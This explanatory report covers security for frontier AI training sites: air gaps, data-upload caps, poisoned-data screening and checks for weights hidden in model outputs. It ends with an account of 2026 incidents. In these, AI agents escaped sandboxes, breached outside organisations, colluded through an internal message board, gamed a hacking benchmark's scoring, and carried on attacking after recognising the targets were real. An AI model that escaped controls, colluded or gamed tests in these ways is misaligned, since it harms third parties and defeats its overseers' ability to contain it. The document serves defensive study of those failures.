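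These checks should catch a swapped or altered part. They are less likely to catch a change made when a chip was designed or manufactured, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a back door inserted at that stage would get around every other protection. The US government has a programme of trusted chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

The chips also need their own protections, such as memory that the host computer can't read. Current products don't provide enough protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, this isolation depends on the host's main processor, and commercial products aren't designed to resist an attacker with physical access.

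All data from outside goes through its own procedure, starting in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans text, images, audio, video and code for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model. Data that passes can move to the internal systems, but flagged data stays in quarantine until a person has reviewed all of it or at least a sample.

People couldn't review everything, so the protection depends almost entirely on the software. A text collection of 20 trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words, and someone who read 250 words a minute, full time, would need 500,000 years to finish it. Even if the software flagged only one passage in 10,000, reading the flagged passages would take one person 50 years.

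No screening software is yet good enough at detecting poisoned text. A poisoned passage can look ordinary, and its effect may show up only later, for instance when a particular phrase prompts the trained model to write faulty code. If the screening software is itself a language model, an attacker can also write text meant to mislead it. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that they don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. In the meantime, they require the staging area and investment in research.

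They also have the developer record which version of the software screened which data, so that it can rescan old data when the software improves. Keeping these records is sensible and takes little work. But if a rescan finds poisoned data that a model has already trained on, the developer has to decide whether to throw away months of training.

### What to order first

The table separates work that can wait until a developer decides to activate SL5 from work that must start earlier. Thiergart and colleagues name construction, hardware procurement and building organisational capabilities as the slow items. The placement of the other items is inferred from what each involves.

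| What the site needs | When to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded data centre and offices | Years before the decision | The shielding belongs in the original construction |
| AI chips with the required protections | Before the chip's design is final | Nobody can add these features to finished chips |
| Vetting and insider-threat teams | Years before | The company has to hire specialists, settle legal questions and screen staff |
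| Supplier contracts and inspections | From the first purchase | A compromised part that is already installed will stay there |
| Detection of poisoned data | Now, as research | No adequate method exists |
| Encryption devices for links between sites | Before the decision | Validated products exist, but every link needs two from different makers |
| System for testing and signing code | Before the decision, with rehearsals | Research stops if approval doesn't work on the first day |
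| Moving the weights into enclaves and cutting outside links | Within the six months | These steps are quick if everything else is ready |

A six-month switch therefore starts from a site that already exists and has been running online. This saves money because the developer can use the site in the meantime, but an intruder could plant altered software while the site is online, and that software would remain inside the air gap. Before the switch, the developer would need to wipe the machines and reinstall all their software, including the startup code, from trusted copies.

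The 2028/2029 target depends most on the chipmakers. Developers have to influence a chip's design years before they can buy it, and the few large suppliers have other customers who don't need protection against attacks by a state. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. A developer that followed the rest of the plan could have its buildings and staff ready in 2029 and still be waiting for chips.

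### A model that misbehaves inside the site

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, among the threats to an SL5 site. But version 0.1 contains no measures specific to such a model. They leave those to later versions because, they argue, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against models.

Defenses against spies and models overlap at the boundary, where the air gap and the cap on outgoing data restrict both. Inside the boundary, they overlap much less. The main purpose of an SL5 site is automated research, so it will be full of agents that write and run code. Background checks and interviews don't work on agents. A rule that two people must approve an action works for a few sensitive operations a day, but not for agents that take hundreds of actions a second.

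The draft confines model-written experiments to machines with few privileges, but it has no rules for reviewing what agents do on those machines, stopping an agent that misbehaves, or checking whether an agent has quietly spoiled the research. A developer would have to write these rules itself.

To stay within the outbound cap, Thiergart and colleagues suggest in the draft that a developer could remove a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. This could make oversight harder, because monitoring systems check that reasoning, among other things, for signs of bad intent. A developer that does this should run its monitoring inside the enclave, where the full text is still available.

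### Gaps in present standards

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) a month before the SL5 draft appeared. The paper surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and applies them to a data centre that has one owner and is used only to train frontier models. Its main finding is that none of these standards was designed for such a site, though they work well for ordinary data centres and many of their controls still apply.

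Ordinary standards place inspection at the boundary of the data centre and between its internal sections, on the assumption that an attack will cross one of those points. But in a training cluster, an enormous volume of data flows directly between chips, through equipment that has no place to inspect it. Under the SL5 draft, the chips encrypt this traffic, which prevents eavesdropping but doesn't reveal whether one of the participating machines has been compromised.

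FAI would also isolate the management network and give it the highest level of protection, because an attacker who takes over one part of it may be able to spread through the whole cluster. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no separate measure for this network and relies on the ordinary controls to protect it. That looks like an omission to fix early.

Checkpoints are another weak spot. Each is a portable copy of the weights, and FAI finds that current standards don't adequately cover who may read or alter it. At an SL5 site, checkpoints would be in the enclave with the other weights.

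Operators also lack agreed names for the theft of weights, the manipulation of a checkpoint or the poisoning of a run, so they can't easily compare incidents or prepare a response. Halting a run to investigate also wastes computing time. FAI recommends written plans for each type of incident, which would at least let a company decide in advance when to stop a run.

NIST's own draft, SP 800-239, followed in July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson wrote it partly in response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. They start from NIST's existing security guidance for scientific supercomputers and look for what it leaves out. AI data centres differ from those supercomputers in their chips, software, workflows and storage. Their outside connections are also used for much more, which may include sharing stored models with other organisations.

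That is close to the opposite of the SL5 design, which has no publicly accessible parts. Guo and Tomlinson help a developer secure a connected data centre, and they cover only its computing environment. They leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a parallel project. Those subjects make up most of the SL5 draft, so a developer could use the two documents together. Both documents are unfinished. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026 and describes its draft as groundwork for later guidelines, which would be voluntary for private companies.

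All three documents favour adapting existing NIST controls over writing a new standard. This makes adoption easier for companies that already follow those controls, but there is still no complete set of requirements for an air-gapped training site that companies could follow and outside inspectors could check. FAI observes that, in the meantime, developers can either treat their training sites like ordinary data centres or improvise.

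## Setting a limit on how much data can leave

The cap on data leaving a weight enclave is one of the simpler measures in the SL5 draft, and it can still work after most of the others have failed. Vetting, signed code and alarms have to keep an intruder out or catch one in time. A cap works because the weights are very large, while most of what people need from the model is small. It therefore protects the weights even if nobody notices the intrusion.

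Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from early 2024, made a detailed case for such limits. It gave about a 25% chance that developers could cheaply use them to make theft impossible without a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. These are rough guesses by someone who says he is not a security expert.

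### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs is

t = 8S / (fR)

where t is the time in seconds, S is the size of the weights in bytes, R is the permitted outgoing rate in bits per second, and f is the share of that traffic the thief could use unnoticed. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, has a size S of 1 terabyte. In the worst case, f = 1, the thief has the whole link. Copying the weights then takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The weights of current models may be larger, since Anthropic described its own as "multi-terabyte" in a February 2026 risk report. Copying time grows in proportion to size, so a 5-terabyte model would take about 15 months at the lower rate.

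Each quantity in the formula is easy to get wrong. S should be the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be smaller than the developer's own file because an intruder who controls the machines can compress the weights before sending them. For example, storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the transfer time but somewhat reduce the stolen model's quality.

R has to be the total for all the links out of the enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own cap of 1 megabit per second, together they could send 10 gigabits per second, enough to copy out a 1-terabyte model in about 13 minutes.

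In practice f is less than 1, because a thief who filled the link for weeks would leave no room for the staff's traffic, and the staff would soon complain. But if the cap is ten times what the staff need, a thief can take most of the capacity without slowing anyone down. The cap should therefore be only a little higher than the staff's actual use.

To choose a cap, a developer can rearrange the formula as R = 8S / (ft). If a 1-terabyte model has to stay safe for a year in the worst case, the cap is about 250 kilobits per second. RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month is a little stricter, averaging about 150 kilobits per second. A thief who used the whole allowance and got everything past the reviewers would need 20 months to steal the model.

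How long a data limit needs to delay a theft depends on how quickly the model loses its value. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks over days or weeks that a response team might interrupt, and leaks over months or years, by which time the stolen model may no longer be worth having. A model loses its commercial value sooner when AI is advancing fast, but it may stay dangerous for longer, because a model that can help with a cyberattack doesn't lose that ability when a better one comes out.

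### What different workloads need

Reading a model's answers takes little bandwidth. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 180 bits of text per second, so a link of 1 megabit per second could supply about 5,600 people reading continuously. Charts and data files need more, but a cap in this range suits a research enclave, where staff ask questions and read results.

Agents write much faster than people read, and they run around the clock. Suppose that 30,000 agents, about as many as work on Anthropic's internal platform, each write 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token, and all of it leaves the enclave. That output would need a bandwidth of 48 megabits per second, which is enough to move a 1-terabyte model out in about 1.9 days.

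Fifty tokens a second is probably too high an average, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. At a tenth of that speed, the theft would take 19 days. A security team watching for it would have a fair chance of catching it, but a cap is supposed to work even when nobody notices the theft.

A public service is even harder to protect. If it sends out a trillion tokens a day, again at 4 bytes each, that is 4 terabytes a day, and a thief who could use all that traffic would have the model in 6 hours. Customers would notice if stolen data replaced every answer, but a thief who could use only 1% of the traffic would have the model in 25 days.

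| Case | Outgoing rate | Share the thief can use (f) | Time for 1 TB | Time for 5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast link without a cap | 100 gigabits per second | 100% | 80 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Research enclave with a cap | 1 megabit per second | 100% | 93 days | 15 months |
| 30,000 agents | 48 megabits per second | 100% | 1.9 days | 10 days |
| Public service | 370 megabits per second | 100% | 6 hours | 30 hours |
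| Public service | 370 megabits per second | 1% | 25 days | 4 months |

The rates for agents and the public service are averages, based on the assumptions above and on uncompressed text. A real service would need a higher cap because demand varies over the day, and a thief could use the spare capacity at quiet times.

Even tiny leaks can add up across many user sessions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagines 128 bytes of stolen data hidden in each session. A 0.64-terabyte model would take more than 40 years to leak at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion. Someone replying to the comment accepted that the method makes sense only if the total data sent out is comparable in size to the weights.

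Redwood Research expected the weights to be larger than the compressed output, at least for a company's most capable model. It argued that a developer expecting to produce vastly more output than it had used in training would do better to spend more on training. It gave the example of a future model writing a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens. Heavily compressed, that output would take up 10 terabytes, compared with 100 terabytes for the weights.

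The output estimate still looks reasonable, since a service that sent a trillion tokens a day would reach 800 trillion in a little over two years. The weight estimate looks too high if "multi-terabyte" means something like 5 or 10 terabytes. Even the compressed output would then be at least as large as the weights, and a cap alone would not protect the model over its lifetime. A cap works less well for cheaper models, because they are smaller and companies use them to produce far more text.

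### Sending less

Thiergart and colleagues state the same condition in the SL5 draft. Their cap assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and they require other controls where this isn't true. The draft doesn't give a rate, so each developer has to calculate its own from the size of the model and the attackers it expects.

If agents need more capacity than the limit allows, a developer can move the systems that exchange the most data with the model into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. This works for training machines and for software that scores thousands of answers and reports only the average. Agents that write and run new code all day can't be moved this way, because the enclave accepts only signed code.

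The enclave can also process the model's outputs and send only what people outside need. If a model writes ten solutions to a problem and a checker picks the best, the other nine can stay inside. The model's written reasoning can also stay inside if the system that monitors it is there too.

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models on the outer network would carry out. A plan might run to a page or two, while the code, commands and error messages needed to complete the experiment could fill hundreds, so far less data would have to leave. However, the experiments may turn out worse because the developer's best model would no longer do the detailed work.

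Compression could help the enclave stay within the limit without changing who does what. Redwood Research proposes keeping copies of a weaker model, whose loss the developer could accept, on both sides of the boundary. Both copies predict the next word of an answer. The enclave sends a correction when the prediction is wrong and almost nothing when it is right. The copy outside uses the corrections to reconstruct the full text.

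In a small experiment reported in the essay, this method needed less than 1 bit per token, compared with 32 bits for uncompressed text at 4 bytes a token. At 1 bit, the 30,000 agents would need 1.5 megabits per second, and stealing a 1-terabyte model at that rate would take about two months instead of two days. The experiment used small models with the usual randomness in their answers switched off, so unfamiliar code written by a frontier model would probably compress less well. Developers could measure the compression on their own traffic before relying on it.

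### Enforcing the cap

A cap set in software is unreliable because an intruder may already control the machine that runs it. The SL5 draft therefore calls for hardware that physically can't send data faster than the permitted rate. In addition to this hardware, Thiergart and colleagues want a running count of outgoing data, checks for unusual traffic and for data hidden in ordinary messages, and regular tests in which staff try to get data out. The hardware must enforce the limit even if all of these other measures fail.

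Redwood Research adds that large data transfers into the site can use one-way links, so the two-way link can be slow. It also suggests using optical splitters to copy the outgoing signal to several independent monitors from different manufacturers, so that one hidden back door doesn't defeat them all. It says the count of outgoing data has to include everything that could carry information, including each message's labels and timing.

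The developer can also reorder the numbers inside the weights at regular intervals without changing how the model behaves. Pieces copied before and after a reordering don't fit together, so the thief has to work out the new order or start again. This would be most useful against the slow thefts that a cap leaves possible.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the limits as "preliminary". They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the model's weights, and security systems can block transfers that use unusual amounts of bandwidth. Anthropic expected to lower the permitted rates over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

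These limits therefore depend on detection, unlike the cap in the SL5 draft, which has to hold when detection fails. They are also meant for weaker attackers, since the full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 has to withstand. It describes the limits as more experimental than the more than 100 other new controls. It also calls them a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which it says may eventually be necessary. The work had the side benefit of making the company find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which any developer that wants a cap will have to do first.

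The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that they made the theft of weights "more time-consuming and detectable" and that employees watched for jobs using unusual amounts of outgoing bandwidth. It also said the limits would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out. None of these documents gives a rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It was more optimistic by October. According to that month's update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototype environments to test how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not have matching physical security. The update has no news about limits on how much data can leave.

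### Checking answers for hidden data

A public service can't lower R very far without turning customers away, so it has to lower f. Rinberg and colleagues study an intruder who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Simple filters can catch long strings of digits or very unlikely text, but a skilled intruder can make the altered answers look natural. Cryptographic proofs that the server ran the model correctly would be a much stronger defense, but they currently take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models the size of those in 2023.

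Rinberg and colleagues instead have a second, trusted server repeat the work. At each step, a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A server with the same weights, question and seed should therefore pick the same token.

Small rounding differences between machines occasionally change the result, so the second server can't require an exact match. Instead, it estimates how likely each token is to have come from an honest run and flags those that are too unlikely. To avoid detection, the intruder can alter tokens only within the small range that rounding differences allow. The check also takes less computation than writing the answer, because the second server can process the finished text all at once.

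They tested the method on openly available models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information to carry stolen data without being detected, and the check wrongly flagged under 1% of honest output. In their example, the method lengthens a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. With f at 0.5%, the public service in the table would lose a 1-terabyte model in 50 days instead of 6 hours. Fifty days gives a security team time to find the intruder by other means, but it is too short for the limit to be the only defense.

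The result is promising, but the 0.5% figure may not hold elsewhere. The trillion-parameter example is more than 30 times larger than the largest model tested, and commercial services change their hardware and software often, which could make honest answers vary more. The second server also needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has another machine to protect, and the method fails if the intruder controls both servers.

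The check also doesn't catch a model that leaks its own weights in its answers, because it confirms only that the model produced the words. It therefore defends against intruders and tampered software, and developers need other methods to contain a misbehaving model.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it was running a prototype of this kind of check on its production inference, to verify that outputs came from a specific set of weights. It had also begun cryptographically signing all of its internal token traffic, which revealed one very rare and harmless fault. The company says it wants to be sure that nobody has altered its models' outputs. It doesn't say how much hidden data the prototype would miss, so there is still no public value of f for a large commercial service.

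### What a limit cannot protect

An intruder who can't take a model away may still be able to use it where it is. Redwood Research considers this considerably less bad than theft, though it could still cause huge problems. The developer can at least end it by shutting the intruder out. A rival can also copy some of a public model's abilities by training its own model on the public one's answers, without access to the weights. A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive or sending data through a slow physical channel such as heat.

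A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect passwords, customers' data or research ideas, because they are small enough to pass through any usable link. At 1 megabit per second, a gigabyte of source code leaves in a little over two hours, and a page of notes in about a sixtieth of a second.

Research ideas may be the most valuable of these. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole the latest methods could therefore save years of work.

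Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these ideas. The ideas also exist in many places, including documents, messages and researchers' memories. The team identified 44 ways to steal them. The experts it consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees can also give ideas away by accident, at a conference or over dinner.

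RAND mainly proposes compartmentalising ideas, so that fewer people know a whole idea and fewer machines hold a complete description of it. At the two highest of its five security levels for ideas, this could mean isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and whom researchers may talk to. These restrictions would interfere with daily research more than protecting weights does, because researchers have to exchange ideas to do their jobs but seldom need to carry a model anywhere.

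A developer can protect its weights and its ideas at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. That is reasonable if the likely thief lacks the chips to train its own model. A state with plenty of chips might prefer to steal the ideas, and a limit on outbound data wouldn't slow that theft.

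## How AI systems reached the internet from test and training environments in 2026

A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights, but an agent needs only a few small requests to break into other people's computers. In 2026, agents did this from test environments that their developers believed were closed, and other agents got online during training. None of these environments was air-gapped, since each still had a path to the internet through a shared service inside the boundary, a gap in a filter, or a connection left on by mistake.

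### A shared service inside the boundary

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test in July with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI's first disclosure, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident* (2026), described a "highly isolated environment" where agents could use the network only to install software packages. The packages came through Artifactory, an internal service that an agent had already used to get online in May. In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it pass their requests to the internet.

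Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had weeks of warning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the chronology. On 8 May, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory had become a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. An OpenAI team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access in late May.

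On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

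OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. But its responders had described the board eight days earlier, and that information didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes monitoring and governance.

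Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They took passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. They also used login details that were already public to access other people's accounts on four more services. In addition, they took over a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. The agents then returned to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

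METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee, is the best outside account of how the agents behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same work under the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

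The agents that started the trouble mostly had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks fit this description, and that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. They then read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about that software. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

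Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm about odd activity on its own network led OpenAI to investigate, and it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. From this, OpenAI learned that its agents were probably the intruders, 55 days after an agent first got online through Artifactory.

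OpenAI cut off outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes on 20 July and later removed Artifactory from them. It also shut down the experimental model and locked away its weights. In its technical report, the company concedes that blocking agents' direct internet connections was not enough while they could reach shared services that were connected. Its new design puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk code and bans both direct and indirect internet access.

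OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it hadn't been running on ExploitGym. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff had an alert, knew what had caused it and let the run continue.

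### A gap in a filter

By September, OpenAI had rebuilt much of its isolation, but the next failure happened under the new controls. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July were insufficient.

The agent was training to do web research in a sandbox that OpenAI had restricted to stored copies of web pages. On 20 September, it had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, and its first attempts to contact other search engines failed. It then reached the live internet through a gap in the filter that controls which domain names a sandbox may look up.

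India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the formal argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) puts the time at 2.5 hours.

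OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm when an alert is in its most severe class. The company hasn't said whether this alert was in that class, but if it was, staff exceeded the limit by at least an hour and a half. The class should include cases where an agent reaches the live internet during a run that was supposed to be offline.

The known harm was slight. The agent sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, one of which asked for the capital of France. But it could have sent other requests by the same path, and it had access for long enough to do damage. In July, by comparison, the agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator access across several clusters.

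OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools until it had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again. It also abandoned the model, even though the training software had correctly penalised the behaviour. In the runs behind the July incident, by contrast, OpenAI found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for probing their surroundings. A penalty may make an agent less likely to repeat an action, but it doesn't undo the action. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that training later resumed with no internet access for frontier models.

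### Tests connected by mistake

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models could reach the internet without finding a flaw. They were doing hacking exercises on machines that Irregular, a security company, had set up for testing. Anthropic had told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the configuration.

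Anthropic began to look for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. There were three victims:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
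- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application.

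The earliest of these runs took place in April, so at least one intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* also reports. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems within days, but it runs a large platform with its own security team, and many of the organisations an agent might come across do not.

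Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began and informed Irregular and the victims on 27 July. It promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and to check the outside companies it uses more strictly. It conceded that either side could have prevented the incidents by checking every network path before the tests began, or caught them sooner by watching the logs as the tests ran. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a catalogue entry written by AI, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training and reorganised internally.

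Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models, told OpenAI on 29 July about a similar incident involving them. OpenAI explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that its models had also been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection on, and the name of a fictional target again matched a real web address. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness and used credentials it found there to operate the site. Irregular paused the tests, repaired the environment and notified those affected. The incident is so similar to the one involving Opus 4.7 that the two models may have been doing the same exercise, though neither developer says so.

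OpenAI adds that the environment produced related incidents with models from other developers, which it doesn't name. The Straits Times lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose models had caused breaches in the preceding months, but doesn't describe what their models did. Irregular called for closer cooperation across the industry in the part of its public comment that PBS quotes.

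Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic alerted Irregular. Two days later, Irregular alerted OpenAI to a second problem that OpenAI hadn't known about. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept it quiet, the misconfigured tests might have continued for months.

### The incidents side by side

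| | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | OpenAI training run, 20 September | Anthropic models at Irregular, from April | OpenAI models at Irregular, reported in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation claimed | "Highly isolated"; package installation only | Stored web pages only | No internet access | No internet access |
| Connection that remained | Package service with its own internet access | Gap in a network filter | Open internet connection | Open internet connection |
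| How the models got out | Exploited unknown flaws | Found the gap | Used the open connection | Used the open connection |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face first; OpenAI on 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring, during the run | Anthropic, 23–24 July, in a later review | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Known harm outside | 41 servers, credentials, private code and some data; accounts on other services | At least 20 queries to a chatbot | Three organisations breached; 15 systems ran a malicious package | One website breached and operated |
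| What changed | Package service removed; two layers of network isolation; wider monitoring | Run ended, model abandoned, tool use paused for the most capable models | Tests stopped; closer monitoring and vendor checks | Tests paused; environment repaired; OpenAI began reviewing its rules for outside tests |

### Ordinary errors, or models that find what is left

These events can be read as a series of engineering mistakes. Somebody gave a package service more access than it needed, somebody wrote an incomplete filter, and two companies misunderstood each other about a setting. A real air gap would have prevented all the harm to outsiders. If staff had brought in the packages on a drive, Artifactory would have had no internet connection to misuse, and a stored web copy on a disconnected machine would not have needed a filter.

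Anthropic argues that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and it contrasts them with OpenAI's, where agents broke through a barrier. This is a fair description of how Anthropic's models got online, but it is less convincing about what they did afterwards. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 worked out early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the research model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in.

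An air gap also wouldn't have prevented everything that happened inside OpenAI. The message board was on an internal machine, so agents could have used it without an outside connection. Agents took control of Artifactory in June by exploiting a flaw in the service itself. Their later attacks on OpenAI's research cluster used material from the internet, so an air gap might have slowed them.

The other reading is that a capable model will find whatever connection is left, so a developer should expect any partial isolation to fail. OpenAI's experience between May and September is good evidence. The company closed the known routes in early July, but agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. It then spent weeks hardening its systems, but an agent got through a different gap. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one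 of the METR investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

Numbers matter here as much as skill. Suppose that each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and real attempts aren't independent, because agents running on the same model tend to try similar things. But the calculation shows how isolation can fail even when most agents stay inside. At OpenAI, the message board made this worse, because an agent that found a route out could tell the others.

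Anthropic found that AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This suggests that most runs end without an agent attacking anyone outside, but the rate is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working internet connection. The count also leaves out other kinds of contact with the internet.

The conditions agents work under also make a large difference. OpenAI's agents were working without the usual safeguards, often on impossible tasks, and with far more computing for reasoning than customers get. The company reports that in preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. If the effect is real, it would reduce the 86% in the example to about 2%, but running 100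 times as many agents would bring it back to about 86%.

The two readings answer different questions, and the record gives some support to both. The mistakes were mostly ordinary. Only the Hugging Face incident is known to have involved previously unknown flaws, and even there the design had given a shared service a connection that agents could use. But software inside the boundary now looks for such mistakes. A gap in an outgoing filter used to matter mainly if an intruder had already got in, and many such gaps must have gone unnoticed for years. A developer that trains agents with tools now has to assume that an agent will find the gap.

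Partial isolation can give staff time to respond, but they have to be able to use it. OpenAI's staff had time in June and again in September, and both times the agents kept running. For work that doesn't need a live connection, removing the connection is safer than filtering it. The incidents don't show how well a full air gap would contain such models, because none of these environments had one. Ordering an air gap also doesn't guarantee that it exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all mistakenly thought the Irregular tests were offline.

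### Who supplied the evidence

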